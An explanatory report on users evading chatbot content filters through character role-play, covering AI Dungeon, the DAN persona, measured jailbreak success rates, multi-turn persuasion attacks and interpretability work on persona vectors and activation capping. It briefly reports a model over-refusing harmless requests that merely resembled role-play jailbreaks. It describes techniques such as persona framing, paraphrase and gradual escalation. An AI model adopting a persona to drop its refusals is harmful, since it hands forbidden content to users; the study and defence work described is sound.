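# The contest between chatbot providers and users who evade content filters through character role-play

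## What are chatbot providers and evading users contesting?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Current chatbots use a large language model, which is software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The company that runs a chatbot and sets its content rules, here called the provider, always forbids some content, such as help with weapons or fraud, sexual material involving minors and, on many services, explicit sex between adults. Some users want the forbidden content anyway, and one of their oldest methods is to have the chatbot play a character who would supply it. Providers respond by changing their models and filters, and some users then try new wording. The two sides are contesting whether a particular reply reaches a particular user's screen, and several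 separate pieces of software help determine that.

### The path of one message

In a harmless, invented example, an online bookshop runs a chatbot that recommends crime novels, and the shop forbids it to give away endings. A customer asks the chatbot who the murderer is in a certain novel.

Before the customer's question, the model receives a system prompt, which contains instructions from the shop that the customer normally never sees. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines a system prompt as the text that sets a model's behaviour, tone, constraints and role. The shop's prompt describes a cheerful bookseller and contains the rule about endings. The customer's request conflicts with that rule, so the model needs a way to rank the two. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), by OpenAI, the company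 behind ChatGPT, explains that the company gives every instruction a level of authority and tells its models to follow the higher one in a conflict. Businesses and users cannot lift the hard rules at the top, but most other rules are defaults, which they can change. For example, a user can get a mocking insult by asking for one, despite a default against abuse, but cannot get help with a bomb.

A separate input filter may check the user's message before the model answers. The filter is often a second model that sorts messages into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of these "classifiers" running at once, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags a message, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases. Chai, a companion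 app, told eSafety that it passes flagged messages to a different model, which answers that the text is inappropriate.

The model itself comes next. Its developer's safety training teaches it to refuse forbidden requests without any outside guard. That training covers general harms such as weapons but not the endings of crime novels, so the bookshop's rule depends on the system prompt alone. Even for general harms the training is incomplete, because, as OpenAI concedes, real use produces more situations than any training process can cover.

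An output filter may then check the reply, perhaps by searching for the murderer's name in this case. On Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities, a pop-up reminds them of the rules when the filter catches a reply.

Account monitoring is slower and covers many conversations. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and examines the summaries together, because some misuse looks harmful only in aggregate. OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Penalties range from a warning to a ban. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, received about 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans. These figures are now old, and because they cover every kind of breach, they don't show how many people tried to trick the model.

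Many services lack some of these parts. eSafety questioned four companion apps about the period from July to September 2025. Chub AI and Nomi did not check both messages and replies across all their models, and Chai did not check replies across all of its models. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, and Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated staff.

### Jailbreaks and role-play evasion

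A bookshop's chatbot declines to tell a customer who the murderer is in a novel. The customer then asks it to play the novel's inspector, long retired, telling a niece about the case over tea. In that role, the chatbot names the murderer. The role-play changed the speaker but not the shop's rule or the information.

The inspector is a persona, the character a chatbot is told to play. The second request is a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation designed to make a chatbot break its provider's content rules. It is also a role-play evasion, because it works through a persona or a fictional scene. If the same inspector would give away the ending of any book in the shop, the customer has found a universal jailbreak, which works for many different forbidden requests.

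Researchers define "jailbreak" differently. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which shares its title with the most famous early persona, "DAN", reserves the term for prompts deliberately written to get past safeguards and obtain harmful content. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) counts any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. It lists three broad techniques: using a persona, disguising the request as a different task, such as translation, and claiming an administrator's privileges. Jailbreaking can also be public-spirited. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who jailbreak suspicious social media accounts to expose them as machines.

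### Assistants and character platforms

Character platforms are services built for role-play, where users create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT mainly for other work and role-play with them only occasionally, for example to rehearse a job interview.

The difference extends to who writes the prompts. The bookshop wrote its own system prompt, whereas on Character.AI members of the public write part of the equivalent text and other members of the public talk to the result. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how Character.AI turns a user's text (a name, a description, a greeting) into prompts that tell the model whom to play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters, and found only a basic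 keyword check, unevenly enforced, on what creators may enter.

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, point out that a model on such a platform is always role-playing. They put 5,000 questions from a public safety test to characters on 16 platforms, without adding a jailbreak. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary models used as a baseline. Getting these answers took little or no evasion. Personas do not explain the whole gap, because many of these platforms deliberately tune their models for looser conversation. A fictional villain's in-character speech also scores as unsafe, though the researchers do not want to eliminate it.

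A character platform can also be on both sides of the contest, because many run on models that other companies built. The platform is the provider to its own users, but the company whose model it rents may see it as a rule-breaker. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* (2023) reports that OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor.ai, a site for explicit role-play, which then had to host its own model.

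### Who evades, and for what

Grosse and Ebert provide the broadest figures on motive. In mid-2024 they surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly, 231 of whom had tried at least once to get an output the chatbot had refused. Of those 231, 129 wanted to explore the system's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with some giving more than one reason. One respondent was writing a book and had run into trouble over a gory scene. Another was sure the chatbot had misread an innocent request. The survey covered any method of getting past a refusal, including simply rephrasing a question, so it doesn't show how many people used a persona. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking" does, and it probably would for the users who were curious.

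People who write adult fiction and romance with chatbots have more at stake. Those who spoke to 404 Media treated character-writing as a craft, and a permanent ban could cut them off from characters they had spent a great deal of time on. They disagree about filters. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities around Character.AI and found some users upset that characters turned sexual unprompted and others annoyed that there was too little sex. *Technically Love* (2026) found that dissatisfaction often followed a perceived tightening of the rules and posters commonly recommended platforms with looser ones.

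The size of this group remains unclear. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts from companion communities. Storytelling and role-play made up about 14% of all posts. Sexual content was the topic of about 8% of the 970 posts about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. These percentages are a poor guide to how people use chatbots, because Fabes searched mainly for the language of attachment and what people post in public may differ a good deal from what they type in private.

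Security researchers break chatbots to report their weaknesses. Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to six models, with and without jailbreaks, and disclosed the results to OpenAI and several other organisations. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its defences. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so the same prompt may be research or a breach of the rules, depending on whether the person typing it has permission.

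Some users intend serious harm. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers OpenAI's bans on romance scammers and influence operations, some of which posed as law firms or American officials. They deceived their victims, but did not necessarily have to deceive the chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who sought malware code in steps after direct requests failed. This was evasion, but the account mentions no persona. In a third case, users did try to use fiction. OpenAI reports that they tried to coax its model into writing stories that sexualise minors. It bans such accounts and, when apparent abuse material is involved, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

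### Rules of very different weight

OpenAI's current policies, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit both terrorism, weapons development and the sexual abuse of children, and real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. They also prohibit "circumventing our safeguards", whatever the content.

Some of these rules reflect little more than a company's taste or commercial caution. In 2023 Character.AI's terms barred anything "vulgar" or "obscene", with the company as sole judge. According to eSafety, Chai and Chub AI let users switch adult material on and off. The same love scene between two adults is therefore an evasion on Character.AI and ordinary use on the other two.

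A user's age can make access to sexual content a legal matter rather than one of taste. Australian codes require online services to keep pornography away from under-18s even where adults may lawfully see it, and Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI decided in October 2025 to bar under-18s from its chatbots. Australian criminal law defines child sexual exploitation material to include text and AI-generated content, so presenting such material as fiction does not exempt it. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography and 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse. Both totals count breaches of its terms and depend on what users chose to report.

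Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that it gets a model to answer. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the highest rates across six models were for political lobbying (0.855), legal opinions (0.794) and pornography (0.761). Adults can lawfully ask for all three in much of the world. The average rate may therefore be a poor guide to harm, since it can be high largely because of requests that only break a provider's own rules, or low despite a few answers that could do real damage.

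### What would make it an arms race

Shen and colleagues call the contest a "cat-and-mouse game", and "arms race" is equally common. "Arms race" should mean that each side changes its methods because the other side changed theirs. Many changes don't fit that definition. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, and began restoring it within weeks, after an outcry from users. Jailbreaks play no part in Fabes's account of the episode. A user who leaves a strict service for a permissive one hasn't answered the filter with a new method either.

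Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 28 accounts that had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. They tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of 11 major groups of similar jailbreaks. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 had an attack success rate below 0.1. The team inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. When they reworded the most effective prompts, changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, changing 5% raised it to 0.778, and changing 10% raised it to 0.857.

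So the fix was real, as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, and it was easy to get round. But the researchers did that rewording themselves, in an experiment. An arms race in the full sense requires users to find a method, the provider to aim a fix at it, and users to then devise another in response.

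## How did the contest unfold from 2021 to 2026?

The first big public fight over a role-play filter began in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reporters at the time described players who complained, cancelled subscriptions and looked for a competitor, but not players who found new ways past the filter. Providers and users began trading fixes and workarounds more quickly once ChatGPT came out.

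### AI Dungeon's filter and the players' revolt

Latitude, a small company in Utah, launched the text adventure game AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. In July 2020 Latitude began using GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. OpenAI made most of its customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI exempted Latitude.

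Latitude's own filters included an optional "safe mode", which removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because it now used more analogies and euphemisms. The company also tried a filter that replaced one violent word with a harmless one, but later dropped it. Both filters looked for particular words, and a language model can write almost any scene without them.

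In April 2021, by OpenAI's account, a new monitoring system showed that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write stories that sexualised children, and OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act at once. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, differs. It says that Latitude became aware of such stories and raised the issue with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. Latitude agreed with the ban but had very little time to enforce it. It could quickly build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off, and it built its own.

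The company switched the filter on in late April without telling the players, some of whom saw only an error message in the middle of a story. It explained the change in a blog post the next day. By then players were finding many false positives. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a mother could not hug her children before leaving for work. The filter also missed passages it should have caught, and players posted screenshots of them.

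Many players objected more to the human reviewers than to the filter's mistakes. Latitude's staff could read a private story once the filter had flagged it, and if the flag looked correct, they might read the same player's other stories. A security flaw made this worse by leaving every story in the game publicly accessible. The player who discovered the flaw downloaded several hundred thousand stories, examined a sample of 188,000, and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31%. Many players had therefore written something they would not want a stranger to read, and Latitude's rules still allowed sexual stories about consenting adults.

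AI Dungeon's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. The moderators of an AI Dungeon server on Discord, a chat service, effectively shut it for a while so that they could sleep. Meanwhile, a new competitor, NovelAI, was building a similar product on an open-source model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, though those members had not necessarily moved their stories to NovelAI.

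The first version of Latitude's filter banned accounts automatically, so it banned some players for text that the model had written. Latitude had given the model extra training on a collection of stories without screening them properly, and it later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe material. As a result, the model sometimes wrote forbidden passages that nobody had asked for.

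Latitude settled the dispute in August 2021. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), when a player's message triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models instead of blocking the player. Those models were slower, but Latitude could apply its own, looser policies to them. That month it also ended human review of private stories, and it later changed its main AI supplier. In its current guide, AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude promises not to flag, suspend or ban users for anything they do in unpublished single-player stories.

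Players thus regained much of their freedom to write adult fiction without having to evade a filter. Latitude kept its ban on content that sexualises children. OpenAI no longer had to process the messages its filter rejected, regardless of what happened to them elsewhere.

### DAN and the first fixes to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December users were getting forbidden replies from it through role-play. In the method that became famous, users asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a second AI to which OpenAI's rules did not apply, and to stay in character. DAN was a simple character by the standards of AI Dungeon, with no backstory or plot. The earliest versions of the prompt mostly repeated, in different words, that DAN was free of the rules.

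Users numbered successive versions of the DAN persona. In February 2023, Vice reported that a Reddit user had posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February. In this version, the character lost points for each refusal and would cease to exist when none were left. DAN 6.0 followed on 7 February, along with a shorter variant called SAM, for "Simple DAN", and OpenAI appeared to have added filters against them the same day. When Vice's reporters tried the persona, ChatGPT accepted the role but, speaking as DAN, declined to say the worst word it knew or to reveal a government secret, though the second refusal proves little because ChatGPT had no such secrets.

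The contest over DAN seems to have had all the steps of an arms race. Users found a method, OpenAI apparently disabled it, and users revised it within days. OpenAI's step is the least certain because the company declined to comment to Vice, so outsiders had to infer each fix from the failure of a prompt that had worked before. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a user could easily mistake a chance refusal for a patch, or a chance success for a way around one.

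People revised DAN for mixed reasons. The creator of version 6.0 objected to what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT and said that exposing its failures would help programmers improve it. Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the episode showed a limit of any safety measure added after a model has learned from abusive text. The alternative Jernite described, preparing cleaner training data, costs much more.

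### A year of jailbreaks, measured

Most accounts of DAN rely on users' reports of what worked, but Shen and colleagues, whose tests the previous section introduced, collected the prompts themselves. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mainly because the users or the forum had labelled them that way. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks. The collection leaves out prompts that people kept to themselves.

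The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, and OpenAI released a more capable ChatGPT with better security in each of those months. Shen and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families with similar wording. Prompts in the basic DAN family averaged 426 tokens. Those in a more elaborate family averaged 934 because they added elements such as a false claim of special privileges and an insistence that the model must always answer.

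Users seem to have written longer prompts because OpenAI's defences had improved. The timing fits, but three peaks in one year are weak evidence. It is also unclear whether the extra text helped. Among the prompts the researchers tested, longer ones had only slightly higher success rates, and the difference was small enough to be chance, so users may have added some of the text in the mistaken belief that it worked.

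The basic DAN family of prompts died out in 2023. Its first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January and its last from 11 October. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may have ended it, and their tests allow a partial check. They put their forbidden questions to three dated versions of the model behind ChatGPT, first directly and then with each of the 55 jailbreaks from the largest families. The figures are attack success rates, where 1 means the model answered every time.

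| Version of the model | Questions asked directly | Average with a jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

Between March and June, when users were reporting one patch after another, the average barely changed. It fell sharply only in November, almost four weeks after the last basic DAN prompt in the collection, so the November update can't have ended that family of prompts. OpenAI may have applied its earlier fixes to the ChatGPT website, which would not have affected the versions the researchers tested through the developer interface. Or users may have dropped the basic prompt because they preferred its longer successors. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

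As the first column of figures shows, the model answered about 41% of the forbidden questions when asked directly, both before and after the November update. OpenAI had somehow made the model refuse the jailbreaks without making it stricter about the questions themselves. The model would not even add one and one when the sum came with one of the disabled prompts. A person who used a typical jailbreak was now much less likely to get an answer than a person who asked directly.

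The update pushed about 71% of the prompts below a success rate of 0.1, but its effect depended heavily on their wording. Random typing errors, which take no skill to add, brought the best prompt back up to as much as 0.857. Translating prompts into Chinese and back, which incidentally changes some words, raised the best rate to 0.600. The average prompt recovered much less, reaching 0.388 with the most successful form of rewording, compared with 0.685 in March. Among 129 prompts from smaller families, three still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

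OpenAI retired these versions of ChatGPT long ago, so the rates don't show how often a current chatbot would answer. The pattern is still useful, because it shows that the fix detected familiar jailbreaks more than forbidden requests.

### Character.AI's filter

Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI could treat a rule-breaking persona as a warning sign, since few people need one to get help with a letter or a spreadsheet. Every conversation on Character.AI has a persona, so its filter had to judge what happened in the scene. Much of the dispute was about how far a romance between two characters could go.

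Some users complained that the filter was too loose and others that it was too strict. Those who thought it had become stricter recommended looser platforms to one another. Their posts show why people wanted to leave, but not how many did or whether the company had changed its filter each time users believed it had.

The clearest tightening of restrictions came after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging among other things that its chatbots had engaged him in sexualised conversations. As the case became public, Character.AI announced that it was changing its models for under-18s to make suggestive content less likely, and improving its detection of messages that broke its rules. It also removed a group of user-made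 characters, which angered users who lost long-running conversations with them.

Two families in Texas filed another lawsuit in December 2024. Days later, Character.AI described a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits on romantic content, along with additional filters on teenagers' messages and the characters' replies. In October 2025, the company decided to bar under-18s.

The company made all these changes in response to a death, lawsuits and the publicity around both, not in response to a new jailbreak. Latitude had similarly responded to pressure from its supplier. On platforms built for role-play, the largest rule changes have tended to result from outside events and pressure rather than from users evading filters.

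### From fictional framing to persuasion

By 2026 the simplest role-play evasions had become unreliable on the leading chatbots. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that claiming a forbidden request is only for a novel used to work but now rarely does. She added that people have broken every chatbot, and that breaking one now takes more psychology than technical skill. This is one well-informed journalist's judgement, not a measurement, but tests of 2026 models support it.

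The newer methods spread an evasion over a conversation. At the bookshop from the previous section, whose chatbot may not give away endings, a customer might chat about how detective novels plant their clues, then ask which characters in this one had an alibi, and then ask about the chapter in which the inspector changes his mind, without ever asking for the murderer's name. A bookseller could reasonably answer each question, but together the answers give away the ending. A filter that examines each message separately would find little to block.

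In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco researchers Conley and Chang compared how often models gave way to single messages and to attacks spread over a conversation. The single-turn test sent 2,006 messages to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The multi-turn test made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted single messages best, gave way to 2.19% of them and to 11.16% of the conversational attacks. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. The highest rate was 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut that rate by about 45 percentage points.

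All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than against single messages, one by almost 35 points. An attacker's persistence can hardly make a model safer, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. The results are evidence that models with excellent single-message scores still fail in conversation, but weaker evidence of how much conversation adds to the failure rate. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so users of the actual chatbots would presumably have met more resistance. Some of the models are also no longer their makers' newest.

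These attacks still use personas. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) lists role-play among the five families of strategy that accounted for most of the conversational results. The others are ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting the information into harmless-looking parts, and gradual escalation. The success rate of each differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points between the most and least resistant models. A persona that fails at the start of a conversation may still be useful later, once the user and the chatbot have been writing the fiction together for some time. Light paraphrase, which had made the best prompts of 2023 work again, was among the three most successful techniques in Cisco's single-message tests.

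Persuasion was already in use at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, when DAN was still circulating. About 2,200 people there tried 21 challenges against eight models, and Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that common social engineering, the ordinary tricks swindlers use to talk people into things, was enough to get past the safeguards. Persuasion is therefore better described as having outlasted the simple persona than as having been invented to replace it.

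Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, have studied those tricks. Lennart Meincke, who led the work, told Penn Today that people can get past a model's protections "with basic persuasion techniques". In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, he doubts that the problem will ever go away completely, given the nature of the technology. The method needs no specialised prompt that a provider could recognise and block, because it uses appeals that are common in innocent conversation.

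The possible harm from jailbreaks has grown since Vice's reporters asked DAN for a swear word. Before Penn Today published the Wharton findings, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to pull Fable and Mythos, then its latest models, over fears that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have shown that Fable 5 was not secure, and published what was supposedly its system prompt, some 120,000 characters long. Anthropic denied the claim. As with the DAN patches of 2023, outsiders had to rely on the word of the jailbreaker and the company.

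## Why does playing a character weaken a chatbot's refusals, and can training fix it?

A chatbot that refuses a forbidden request will sometimes grant it when playing a character. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Both come from the way developers train models, so a provider can't remove them by blocking prompts one at a time. Researchers have since traced part of the effect inside models and tried several kinds of training to reduce it.

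### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Pretraining teaches a chatbot's model to continue almost any kind of text. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of those requests. These objectives conflict when a prompt calls for a response that pretraining and instruction training favor but safety training discourages.

Suppose the bookshop from the earlier sections had trained its model never to give away an ending, instead of only putting the rule in a system prompt. A customer asks the chatbot to play the retired inspector and stay in character, then asks, as the niece, who did it. Instruction training favours an answer in the inspector's voice. So does pretraining, because in fiction an old detective who starts telling the story of a case usually finishes it. Only safety training favours a refusal, and it may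 be too weak to outweigh the other two.

The DAN prompt used both kinds of pressure, giving detailed instructions for playing the character and demanding that each reply start with the character's name. The researchers tested their reasoning on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 32 forbidden requests. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when the prompt made it open with an eager phrase, and 6% when the prompt made it open with a plain greeting. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an eager opening, though it can easily follow a greeting.

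Mismatched generalisation does not require such pressure. It occurs when safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. Suppose the bookshop's training examples all show customers asking about endings in ordinary questions. A customer then requests a rhyming toast for the inspector's retirement dinner, covering his most famous case. The model learned to write toasts in pretraining, but none of the shop's examples connected toasts with the rule about endings, so it names the murderer in the second verse.

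Role-play can exploit both weaknesses, which need different fixes. More training examples can fill a gap in coverage, but they help less with competing objectives, because the conflict is part of the training itself. GPT-4 built on a published method that penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, even during safety training.

Both problems persist in larger models. GPT-4 resisted the most effective role-play prompt in the 2023 tests somewhat better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering 75% of requests rather than 97%. But it was more vulnerable to requests written in a computer encoding. It could read them and answered about a third, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them.

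By 2023, Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play. Three of four popular role-play prompts got no forbidden answers from it, and the fourth got them for 9% of requests. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside these prompts, and for every forbidden request, at least one of the 28 methods tested worked. Claude had apparently learned to refuse prompts that looked like role-play jailbreaks, whatever they asked for, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

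Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had no access to the companies' models or training data, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Researchers can look more closely at models that anyone can download.

### What a persona changes inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers find character traits in these activations using "persona vectors", which Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and colleagues introduced in 2025. For a trait such as flattery, researchers average the activations for replies that show the trait and subtract the average for replies that don't. The difference is the persona vector, which records how the numbers shift together when the trait is present. Researchers can monitor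 the trait by measuring how far a reply's activations lie in that direction, or strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting the vector as the model writes, without retraining.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), some of them also at Anthropic, used a similar method in *The Assistant Axis* to locate the default assistant among other characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also recorded the models answering as themselves. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were near it, while ghosts, bards and sea monsters were far away. The "assistant axis" is the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

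When the researchers asked forbidden questions directly, the three models gave harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt also assigned a persona likely to comply, they did so 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made harmful replies much rarer, and the models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. Pushing them the other way made harmful replies slightly more common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and the replies changed with them.

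Distance from the assistant persona is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked for something forbidden in a second message. The second reply was more likely to be harmful when the first was further from the assistant persona, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role produced more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

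This fits the idea of competing objectives. Safety training seems to attach refusal partly to one character, so telling the model to play someone else also weakens the refusal. The attachment may start in pretraining. When the researchers added the same direction to models that had only been pretrained, the models more often described themselves in terms that suited therapists and consultants. Safety training probably builds on these helpful human types.

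Providers could use the axis to keep a model closer to its default. The researchers set a floor on how far the activations could move from the assistant, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer it makes this change:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v for the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ for the position along that axis and τ for the floor. If the floor is 10, the formula adds 3 toward the assistant when the position is 7 and changes nothing when the position is 12.

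Capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But even from the lowest starting rate, 65.3%, a 60% cut would leave about a quarter of the forbidden questions with harmful answers. None of the four tests measured role-play, and because capping keeps the model close to its assistant persona, it might well make harmless characters such as ghosts and pirates duller too.

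The floor also has to be adjusted separately for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, where 1 means the same direction. In all 30 other languages, ordinary replies without a persona fell below the floor that suited English, so capping would have altered replies that needed no correction.

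Languages with less text on the web tended to start nearer the role-playing end. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if safety training covered those languages less well, but Yoo and colleagues could not examine the training data to check. Strong steering towards the assistant still cut clear, useful help with harmful requests under one role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages.

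### Characters on 16 platforms

Researchers can use character platforms to compare refusals across many personas. Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented the platform tests introduced in the first section at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They chose 16 popular services, ranging from Character.AI and JanitorAI, each with over 100 million monthly visits, to Botify AI, with about half a million. On each service, they tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others. They divided the same 5,000 questions among the characters in each group, 50 per character. The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy violations and dangerous information.

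The least safe platform, Joyland, gave unsafe answers to about 80% of the questions, and the safest, LoveScape, to just under 39%. All ten ordinary models in the comparison had unsafe rates below 25%. Platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the median unsafe rate was around 80%. Few of the characters' safe answers were refusals.

Looser tuning may explain part of that gap, so differences between characters on the same platform are more informative. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones about 10 points less often. Villains, criminals, sex workers and makers of adult content were more than 15 points above average. Characters cast as the user's enemies were 8 points above average, and those cast as the user's friends were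 4 points below. A character's race made almost no difference, and male and female characters had similar rates of unsafe answers.

The researchers worry less about a cruel character speaking cruelly than about a fictional criminal giving advice that would help with a real crime. But villainous characters are only part of the problem. If a humble character gives unsafe answers 10 percentage points less often than the platforms' average of 65.1%, it still gives them about 55% of the time, roughly three times the 17.7% rate of ordinary models.

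The platforms' own training may account for much of the rest. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that training models to play particular characters made them worse at refusing harmful requests, whether the character was admirable, like Stephen Hawking, or unpleasant, like Gaston. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a model trained to have an evil character gives harmful answers when a request's framing matches that character.

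Wei, Zhang and Tyson also trained a program to predict which characters would be unsafe from their personality, occupation, popularity and other features. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a program misses unsafe characters or wrongly flags safe ones. The test left out characters between the average and the clearly unsafe group, which are presumably the hardest to classify, so the program would probably score lower on all of a platform's characters. It could still warn an author before publication that a character is likely to be unsafe. Platforms may hesitate to act on such warnings, because popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was significant on eight.

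### Training refusals that don't depend on the persona

One remedy for refusals weakened by a persona is to train the model to treat a forbidden request the same way whichever character it is playing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this by pairing a plain request with the same request inside a jailbreak. The model first answers the plain version and is then trained to give that answer to the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the idea to 100 harmful requests and includes role-play among the disguises.

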